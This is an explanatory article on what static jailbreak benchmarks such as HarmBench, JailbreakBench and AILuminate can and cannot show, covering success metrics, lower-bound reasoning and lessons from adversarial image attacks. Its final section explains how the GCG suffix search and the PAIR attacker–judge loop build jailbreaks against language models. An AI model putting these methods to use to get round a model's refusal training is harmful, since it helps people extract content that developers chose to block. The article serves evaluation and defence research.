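# What static prompt benchmarks can and cannot show about multi-turn, adaptive and agentic attacks on language models

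## What does a static prompt benchmark measure?

A static prompt benchmark is a set of prompts fixed before a test begins. A tester sends them to a language model and counts how often the model answers in a way its developer tried to prevent. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, some of it harmful, and developers then train them further to refuse certain requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs.

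A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user might present the request as a scene in a film, say, or add a string of odd characters that a search program has found to work. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful goal $G$, find a prompt $P$ such that

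$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \mathrm{True}.$$

Here $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's response, and the judge is the person, model or simple program that decides whether the attack succeeded. $P$ can be any text of any length, but a static prompt benchmark tests only the few values of $P$ that its makers wrote in advance.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from its user's task. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats prompt injection as the general mechanism and jailbreaking as the special case in which the user writes the instructions to get around a safety policy. Injection matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a browser or an email client, in a loop, reading each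 result before choosing the next call. Agents can take actions as well as produce text, and much of what they read comes from strangers.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, separate black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read replies, from white-box attackers, who also have the model's parameters and gradients. They exclude attackers who retrain the model or write the opening words of its reply. Chao and colleagues also exclude changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. These choices determine which attackers a score covers, since a model may resist an attacker who can send only one message but fail against one who has its weights.

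### One item, from behaviour to average

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to disclose a family soup recipe. Disclosing the recipe is the behaviour, meaning the outcome the attacker wants, regardless of how the request is worded. A benchmark designer writes a prompt that asks for the recipe, either directly or in some disguised form. The tester sends that prompt in a new conversation and stores the single response, which a judge labels a success or a failure for the attacker. The tester repeats this for every other prompt in the benchmark and reports the share of responses labelled successes.

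The judge usually compares the response with the original request and doesn't receive the disguised version. Xu and colleagues explain that this is because the disguise may change the wording so much that it hides the attacker's intent. Goel and colleagues also give the judge the plain prompt along with the response.

The definition of a successful attack is a convention. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success for the attacker if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, so a soup recipe with the wrong quantities would still count. They do this to measure a model's safety separately from its competence. For copyrighted text they use a stricter test, which checks whether the protected passage appears. They also found that changing the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may generate could shift the success rate by up to 30% under the string-matching judges of earlier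 papers. They fixed this number at 512, whereas the default in JailbreakBench is 150.

Judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six of them on 300 prompts and responses that three experts had labelled. A rule that looks for set phrases agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless cases as successful attacks. Llama-3-70B, an open model given a tailored instruction, agreed 90.7% of the time. The HarmBench judge agreed 78.3% of the time, largely because it wrongly flagged harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Using different judges can easily produce a difference of a few points between two published scores.

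### A list of behaviours or a list of attacks

People call two kinds of benchmark "static". One fixes a list of behaviours but leaves the method of attack open, so testers can use any attack, including one that learns from the target. The other fixes the finished attack prompts, so testers don't search for new ones during the test.

A model has no single score on a list of behaviours, because the score depends on the attack. Chao and colleagues ran several attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using the same 100 behaviours and the same judge each time. A popular hand-written template succeeded on none of the behaviours, while an attack that combined a hand-tuned prompt with random search succeeded on 90%.

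AdvBench, an early and much-reused set, fixes only behaviours and target outputs. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built it in two parts. One holds 500 harmful strings, which the attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly. The other holds 500 behaviours written as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success and a human may have to judge whether the model made one. Because the behaviours already read like requests, a tester can send them unchanged, which makes AdvBench the weakest kind of static prompt benchmark. Zou and colleagues sent 388 of them this way as a baseline, and the attack success rate was 0.0% for both Claude 1 and Claude 2, two models from 2023. This baseline did not distinguish the models, although they differed widely under a stronger attack. When the researchers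 added suffixes optimised on other models, and counted a behaviour as broken if any suffix worked, the success rate rose to 47.9% for Claude 1 and 2.1% for Claude 2.

HarmBench consists of 510 fixed behaviours, of which 400 are text and 110 pair text with an image, and a pipeline for attacking them. An attack method receives the behaviours and generates test cases, the target model completes them, and a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained as a classifier decides which completions show the behaviour. HarmBench is therefore more than a set of single-turn prompts, as it is often described. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) discusses it under a heading about single-turn datasets, which is fair because the scoring takes one test case and one completion. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes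 it as closely tied to automated attack generation, beyond its use as a static test. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and found no attack that worked on every model and no model that resisted every attack.

Direct Request, one of the 18 methods, just sends the behaviour as the prompt. Chao and colleagues note that Mazeika and colleagues also released the jailbreak strings from their experiments. A "HarmBench score" might therefore come from plain requests, a replay of old attack strings, or a new attack on the model being tested, and these differ greatly in how far they can be trusted as evidence of robustness.

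Of HarmBench's 510 behaviours, 100 come with a passage of context, which makes the request more specific and the answer harder to find elsewhere. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 behaviours sampled from each of several sets. The search found answers to half of the AdvBench sample and none of the contextual HarmBench sample.

JailbreakBench keeps harmful behaviours and finished jailbreak prompts in separate lists. The behaviour list has 100 entries, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so results on these benchmarks are not fully independent. The prompt list includes the responses and verdicts the prompts produced, and it grows as researchers submit more. The judge model is Llama-3-70B. The benchmark also has 100 harmless behaviours on matching topics, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly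 safe on the harmful behaviours alone. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless ones.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a fixed set of prompts written in advance. It has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, and each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune a model to them. (The paper describes a tenth of the practice set as public and the rest as available on request, but the MLCommons website describes all 12,000 as public.) Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, and the other half imitate someone who knows a little about safety training and might claim to be a safety researcher. The tested model gives one response to each prompt, and a group of models labels that response as violating or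 not.

AILuminate then turns the percentage of violating responses into a grade, mostly by comparing it with a reference score from the two best-scoring small open models. "Good" means roughly as many violations as the reference, and "Very Good" means half as many or fewer. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is 0.1% of responses. A buyer can learn from a "Good" grade how a system compares with the reference on these prompts, but would need the underlying percentage to judge the level of risk.

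In October 2025 the consortium added a jailbreak benchmark, still in draft, that rewrites 1,200 of the practice prompts using known tricks such as role-play and translation. The rewritten prompts are single-turn, and MLCommons does not publish them. Goel and colleagues report how much the share of safe responses drops from the plain prompts to the rewritten ones. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 models did as well on the rewritten prompts as on the plain ones. The test is harder but still static, because the rewriting follows methods chosen beforehand and does not adapt to the target's responses.

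### How to count successes

The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), a term that covers several quantities. An invented example shows how they differ. An attacker makes five attempts at each of four behaviours, and 1 marks a success.

| Behaviour | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Try 5 | Any success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Explain the card trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
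| Give away the film's ending | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Print the crossword answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

ASR per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed, here 8 of 20, or 40%. ASR per behaviour is the share of behaviours that count as broken, which needs a rule for combining the attempts. The common rule is that one success is enough, and the result is ASR@k:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts at behaviour } i \text{ succeeds}\right].$$

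ASR@5 counts all five attempts and is 3 of 4, or 75%, while ASR@1 counts only the first column and is 25%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) stresses that ASR with several tries is a fraction of goals and does not directly measure the fraction of responses that were harmful.

The first column is a bit of an accident, since the attempts could have come in another order. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact way to average over the orders. If $M$ stored attempts at a behaviour include $s$ successes, a random choice of $k$ of them contains at least one success with probability

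$$1 - \binom{M-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}.$$

For $k=2$, this gives 0% for the soup, 40% for the card trick, 100% for the film and 70% for the crossword in the table, which average to an ASR@2 of 52.5%. ASR@1 is 40%, the same as ASR per attempt.

More attempts raise the measured success rate even when the attack is no better. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with a fixed probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that when $p$ is 1%, 90 attempts raise the chance to about 60%. Applying the formula to an average across behaviours can mislead, because some behaviours are harder to elicit than others. With the table's overall rate of 40%, the formula gives 92% of behaviours broken after five attempts. The actual figure is 75%, because every attempt at the soup recipe fails and repeated successes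 on the film count only once.

Results also depend on what counts as an attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a test that sent the same prompt 100 times for each behaviour to a model set to always give its most likely answer. The draws differed only through small irregularities in the computing, so counting them as 100 attempts would overstate both the attacker's effort and the model's resistance. For attacks that take several messages, *SEMA-Auto* (2026) counts a whole conversation as one attempt and judges the last reply, though it notes that one could count each turn instead. Jain and colleagues use ASR@15 to mean success within 15 fresh conversations, where the attacker remembers the earlier ones but the target does not.

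Papers often mix these quantities. In one comparison of commercial models, Zou and colleagues took a single deterministic response per prompt from the GPT and Claude models, but counted an attack on Google's PaLM-2 as successful if any of eight sampled responses complied. They disclose this difference but report the results in the same table. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of this kind. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, credits HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, with standardising important parts of safety testing, but still found organisations using different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts.

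### Why testers use fixed prompts anyway

The most obvious reason to reuse stored prompts is that generating new attacks takes a lot of time and computation. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, the search method of Zou and colleagues, took about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, producing one test case for each of the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench would take over 130 hours, and a tester would have to start again for the next model. GCG also needs 256,000 queries per behaviour, according to Chao and colleagues, whereas a stored prompt needs one.

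Fixed prompts also make a result easier to repeat, because anyone with the prompt, the model version and the settings can rerun the test and check the verdict. The result of a live search depends on chance and on the skill of the attacker, which is often another language model that may itself refuse to write the attack.

Static benchmarks also let testers compare models. If two models face the same prompts and the same judge, the difference in their scores has to do with the models. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers on automated attacks, which overlapped so little that nobody could rank the methods. Jain and colleagues, whose benchmark generates every attack live, grant that released collections of attacks give testers a common set of inputs for comparing systems. A static benchmark is probably the right tool for a developer who wants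 to know whether an update broke something.

### What a single fixed prompt holds constant

The comparison works because the tester holds constant most of what an attacker could vary. An attacker could revise a prompt using feedback from the model, but a static prompt stays the same whether the model refuses flatly or nearly complies. Ghosh and colleagues concede that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate" than AILuminate reports. In a preliminary study for the same project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five optimisation steps.

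A static benchmark also fixes the number of attempts, normally at one. A model that discloses the soup recipe one time in fifty will usually pass that item, even though a user who keeps asking will usually get the recipe.

The prompt arrives in an empty conversation, so there are no earlier turns in which the user could have built up a harmless-looking context or split the request into parts. Ghosh and colleagues list hazards that emerge over a long dialogue as outside AILuminate's scope.

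The environment is also fixed, and most of these tests have hardly any. HarmBench's contextual items include a document, but it comes with the benchmark, and the model can only reply in text. No third party can change a web page during the test, and the model has no tools for sending an email or deleting a file. Benchmarks for agents, such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm, therefore have to supply the tools.

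## When is a static score a lower bound on attack risk?

The argument for treating a static score as a lower bound is that an attacker who can reword a prompt, retry it or lead up to it over several messages can also send the benchmark prompt unchanged. The best such attacker should therefore succeed at least as often as the benchmark prompts do. This argument depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

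To put it exactly, let $p(x,a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ achieves behaviour $x$ on a particular system. An attack can be one fixed prompt, or a procedure that picks each prompt in light of the model's earlier replies. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Each behaviour has a weight $w(x)$, and the weights add up to one, so a benchmark of $n$ behaviours normally gives each a weight of $1/n$. The worst-case rate is

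$$R(A)=\sum_x w(x)\,\max_{a\in A}\,p(x,a).$$

The maximum sits inside the sum because an attacker can use a different attack for each behaviour. Now let $S$ be the set of static prompts, and suppose that $A$ contains all of them. Every option in $S$ is then also an option in $A$, so for each behaviour

$$\max_{a\in S}\,p(x,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\,p(x,a).$$

Multiplying both sides by $w(x)$, which is never negative, and adding up over the behaviours gives $R(S)\le R(A)$. (If $A$ is infinite, a supremum replaces the maximum and the proof is the same.)

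In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define nearly the same quantity for image classifiers and call it adversarial risk. They note that any attack gives a valid lower bound on it.

### How loose the bound can be

Suppose a benchmark tests 100 behaviours with two prompt templates, and each template succeeds on four behaviours, with no overlap. That makes 8 successes in 200 attempts (4% per attempt) and 8 broken behaviours out of 100 (8% per behaviour). Both figures are lower bounds on $R(A)$, but 8% is the tighter bound because an attacker will use whichever template works. If an adaptive attacker then breaks 60 of the 100 behaviours, "at least 8%" is still true but of little use for planning, because the attacker's success rate is more than seven times as high.

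The way testers combine attack results can loosen the bound further. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticises papers that calculate an error rate for each attack and then report the highest. In his example, each of $n$ attacks fools the classifier on a different one of $n$ images. The highest error rate is $1/n$, but an attacker who chooses the right attack for each image succeeds on all of them. With 100 behaviours and 100 such templates, the best single template would score 1%, while choosing the right template for each behaviour would score 100%. Goodfellow recommends taking the maximum for each example and then averaging, as in the formula for $R(A)$.

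The bound is tight when $S$ contains, for each behaviour, an attack as good as any in $A$. This is plausible for an attacker who copies a few well-known jailbreaks from a forum and gives up if they fail, provided the benchmark includes those jailbreaks. It is much less plausible for one who can work on a single model for a week.

When responses are random, extra attempts raise the measured rate, so a benchmark that sends two prompts for the same behaviour and counts any success can record a higher rate than the better prompt would achieve alone. That rate is a lower bound only for an attacker who can send both prompts. The simplest fix is to treat sending both as a single attack and check whether it belongs to $A$. The measured score is also an estimate, so on a small benchmark it can exceed the true rate by chance.

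### The conditions

The static score and the attack risk have to refer to the same system, with the same model version, system prompt and filters, since a score for a bare model may overstate the risk from a product with safeguards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that developers of closed models often change versions silently and alter the safety layers. A score from March may therefore not bound the risk in June, and the survey recommends repeating the evaluation over time.

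The benchmark's behaviours and their weights must also match what the attacker cares about. Suppose that, in the example above, an attacker cares about only 50 of the 100 behaviours, and all eight successes fall among the other 50. The static prompts give a lower bound of zero for this attacker, and the 8% score doesn't measure the risk they pose.

The static score and the attack risk must also use the same definition of success. The lifecycle survey warns that a jailbreak that produces unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email. A 20% success rate at producing text is therefore not a lower bound on the rate at which an agent takes harmful actions. The judge must also not count harmless responses as successes, because this can push the score above the true rate. Successes that the judge misses only make the bound looser.

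Finally, the attacker must be able to send the static prompts. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can't type into the user's chat window, so a score for user messages doesn't bound what that person can do. Goodfellow mentions services that ban accounts for trying many attacks. A ban might stop an attacker from sending a long list of prompts from one account, but an attacker with a copy of the model could test the list privately and send only the prompt that works.

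Using a static score as a bound means comparing two attack success rates, so the warnings of Chouldechova and colleagues about such comparisons apply. This comparison is also harder because nobody has measured one of the two rates.

If the conditions hold, a bad result under a narrow threat model carries over to any broader one that contains it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use this reasoning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers, to justify studying attackers who may change each pixel only slightly. They argue that a classifier that fails against this restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against real attackers, who have more freedom, although resisting the restricted attacker doesn't imply resisting real ones.

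### High scores and low scores

A high static score is therefore strong evidence of a weakness. If stored prompts break 40% of the behaviours, an attacker who can send those prompts can break at least 40%, even without adapting them. A score of zero gives only the bound $R(A)\ge 0$, which holds for any model.

Attackers may succeed more than 2% of the time against a model that scores 2% on a static benchmark, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to read a low score as an upper bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the underlying asymmetry, which is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method does.

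Ordinary machine learning probably encourages people to misread a low static score as evidence of low attack risk. A model's average loss on held-out test data is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on new data from the same source, so a low test loss is evidence that the model will do well on such data. Uesato and colleagues observe that the result of testing against one particular attack is instead biased downwards from the true adversarial risk. A good result may mean that the model has few weaknesses, or that it has many that this attack fails to find. They call the difference between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

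A tester can often reason about obscurity in advance, though nobody can compute it directly, by asking whether the test would have found a weakness if one existed. A fixed list of old prompts often would not find one in a new model, because the developer may have trained the model on those prompts or similar ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly distinguishes between refusing specific wordings of a request and avoiding the harm however someone asks for it. It recommends that evaluations report the usual benchmark score along with how consistently a model behaves across rewordings with the same meaning and how much success rates differ between known and novel attacks.

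### What zero successes can establish

Statistics can supply an upper limit, but for a narrower quantity. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently from some distribution, and a randomly drawn prompt succeeds with probability $\pi$. The chance of seeing no successes is $(1-\pi)^n$. To get a 95% upper limit, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for $\pi$. The general formula, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for small medical trials, is

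$$\pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 300 prompts and no successes, the limit is 0.99%, or about 1%. A handy approximation is $3/n$. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial produced no adverse events, and the warning applies equally well to jailbreaks.

The limit applies only to the average success rate over the distribution of prompts that the tester sampled. An average of 1% is compatible with one prompt in every hundred working every time, and an attacker needs to find only one of these. The attacker may also use prompts that the distribution would never produce, to which the limit doesn't apply. The limit also assumes that the prompts were drawn independently, and 300 rewordings of the same request provide much less information than 300 separate draws. Many benchmarks are not random samples, because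 their makers wrote or selected the items by hand.

Even for the average, a benchmark can be too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a laboratory that runs AdvBench and sees no harmful outputs. If the harm has a base rate of 1%, the laboratory can claim a tenfold shift in belief towards safety, but at a base rate of one in 10,000 it can claim only that the harm rate is below one in 174. (The formula gives this figure for 520 prompts, slightly more than the 500 behaviours that Zou and colleagues describe.) Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the belief in safety at the one-in-10,000 base rate would take 13,862 prompts, but the public benchmarks it considers have at most 2,100.

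Random tests can miss failures that a deliberate search would find. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An adversary looking for the failure might find it quickly, and if a capable adversary can't, that is better evidence of robustness than passing the million tests.

### Kerckhoffs and the knowledgeable attacker

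The principle that a defender should assume a well-informed attacker is much older than machine learning. Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He used "system" to mean the tables, code books and machines, not the key, which the users could change. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle more briefly as "the enemy knows the system," as Petitcolas (2023) recounts in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.

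Kerckhoffs was complaining about bad evaluation as much as bad ciphers. He was astonished that scholars recommended systems for wartime use that a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve in under an hour. He tells of a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war when an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer had it translated within a few hours. (Luckily for the secret, the officer was the minister's son.)

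Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher need only stay unbroken for three or four hours, since battlefield orders are soon out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer. Besides, once the enemy has broken one message, they can instantly read every other message that uses the same key. Jailbreaks raise much the same issue, since one person may work for days to find a prompt that others can copy in seconds.

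Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. This covers fresh random numbers for each input, but not the design of the defence. A static benchmark departs from this principle when its makers wrote the prompts before the defence existed, because they couldn't have designed those prompts to exploit how the defence works.

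### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned how much this matters from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Following the gradient step by step typically produces an image that the classifier mislabels. Papers usually report the accuracy that remains under attack, so the lower bound on attack risk appears as an upper bound on true robustness.

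Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient missing, random or misleading. Standard attacks therefore failed to find the altered images that would fool the classifier, even though such images still existed. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the original papers' threat models.

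Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no smooth gradient for an attacker to follow. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Their own results already contained a warning sign. Images that fooled a different model cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should have done better than that. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

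| Defence | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy under the adapted attack | Adapted attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

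The researchers who introduced random resizing considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Uesato and colleagues credit the guided denoiser with real progress against attackers who can't see the model, so its 75% score was misleading only as a claim about attackers who can.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose inventors tested them against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless circumvented all thirteen recent defences they chose from the main conferences. Many of the papers proposing these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one, so an attack that was originally adaptive became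 a static test.

k-Winners-Take-All, in the last row of the table, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the input make the output jump. The original evaluation used short gradient attacks and images transferred from another model. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for more steps and saw that it was finding successful images more or less by chance. They plotted the error around ordinary images, found it flat with sudden jumps, and concluded that a gradient at a single point was useless. They solved this by averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

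"The Odds are Odd" presented another of the thirteen defenses, which detected attacks by adding noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores shifted. The paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that existing attacks produced images either abnormally close to the boundary between two classes or abnormally far past it. They instead made images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and accounted for the added noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate on unaltered images.

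These attacks were not especially laborious, but they did require thought about the particular defence. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a keystroke-by-keystroke recording of one break, which took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and describes that as fairly typical. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. This counts against collecting better attacks into a bigger fixed suite as a remedy.

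Checklists have the same problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random search succeeding where gradient attacks fail, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers still came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound.

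Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for adversarial training on its own, which kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the method as holding up in tests, though it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models and went back to testing defences on fixed sets of known prompts.

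### Proofs and failed attacks

A failed attack shows that $p(x,a)$ is low for that attack. If a proof of robustness establishes that $p(x,a)\le u$ for every behaviour and every $a$ in $A$, then $R(A)\le u$, even when $A$ includes attacks that nobody has thought of. Cryptographers aim for guarantees of this form. As Nasr and colleagues explain, they typically define security over all attackers within some limit on computation. No number of tests can establish such a claim, although repeated failure by skilled attackers who know the defence is a good reason to take it seriously.

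Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs for image classifiers usually show that no change below a certain size will fool the classifier on a specific set of images. These proofs guarantee nothing about other images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the changes one leading method can rule out are typically smaller than changes people fail to notice.

Image researchers can define a useful $A$, such as every image within a given distance of the original. But a chatbot user can send any text, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour. A proof covering only prompts within a few characters of a stored one would leave out most of what jailbreakers do.

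## How do GCG, PAIR and TAP search for a prompt that works?

A tester can't try every possible prompt, so estimating what a determined attacker could do requires searching for prompts that work. Three search methods from 2023 appear throughout the jailbreak literature. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the target model's gradients to build a string of odd-looking tokens. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) have a second language model write and rewrite prompts in ordinary English. Replaying prompts from an earlier search is a very different test from running the search again.

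### GCG

GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues, leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix to it. The attacker needs the model's weights, and supplies the request, a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens and a target opening, meaning the first words of a compliant answer. For the soup recipe, the target opening could be "Sure, here is the family soup recipe". GCG then changes the suffix to make that opening more likely. If the request and suffix are the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the target opening is $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the loss is

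$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

If the opening has eight tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the loss is about 5.5 and the model has a 1 in 256 chance of producing the whole opening. At 95% each, the loss is about 0.4 and the chance is 66%.

Zou and colleagues target the opening of the response because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to keep complying. They found it risky to target only the first word, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

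Each step of the search has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each suffix token. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token took its place. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Pick 512 of those swaps at random, and run each of the 512 altered prompts through the model to get its exact loss.
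3. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start again from the new suffix.

The gradient alone can't identify the best swap because it describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is never tiny. Checking every swap exactly would take too much computation. With 20 token positions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, like Llama 2's, there are 640,000 possible swaps at every step. GCG's published setting of 500 steps with 512 candidates each needs $500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$ evaluations, plus 500 gradient computations, so a whole run takes less computation than checking every swap at a single step.

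GCG runs for a fixed number of steps. No judge takes part in the search, so a tester still has to generate a response with the finished suffix and check whether it shows the behaviour. At each step, GCG applies the best of the 512 swaps, even if that swap raises the loss.

An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but tests replacements at only one position in each step. With the same number of evaluations, GCG got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to reproduce 88% of a set of harmful strings exactly, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

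Zou and colleagues also describe a universal version, which looks for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the losses over 25 requests, and over several models if the attacker wants the suffix to work on other models too. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked on 84% of requests that were not used to optimise it, compared with 56% when each request had its own suffix.

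### PAIR

PAIR needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, several of whom went on to build JailbreakBench, use three models: an attacker that writes prompts, the target, and a judge. One round goes like this:

1. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, along with a short note on how to improve on the last one. Its instructions state the behaviour and give examples of a general approach.
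2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge labels the answer. If it is a success, PAIR returns the prompt and stops.
4. Otherwise the prompt, the answer and the label go into the attacker's history, and the attacker tries again.

In the soup example, the attacker might first pose as a cookbook editor. If the target declines because the recipe is private, the attacker reads that reason and might next claim to be a member of the family.

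Chao and colleagues run 30 of these streams in parallel, each with at most three rounds, so PAIR sends at most 90 queries per behaviour. The streams use three sets of instructions, which favour role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna-13B.

PAIR runs each stream for only three rounds. When Chao and colleagues let the streams run longer, they found most jailbreaks in the first or second round, and past about 50 rounds the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR's success therefore probably comes more from its 30 fresh starts than from repeated revision.

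The result also depends on the attacker and judge models. PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of behaviours with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, but on only 69% with GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-3.5's safety training interfered. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely labels a harmless answer a jailbreak. However, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks in their check, and each time it misses one, PAIR discards a prompt that worked and keeps searching.

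A successful PAIR search against Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost about three cents, whereas GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 GB of graphics memory. The usual comparison of query counts, a few dozen for PAIR and 256,000 for GCG, is less informative because GCG's queries run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can log them or ban the account.

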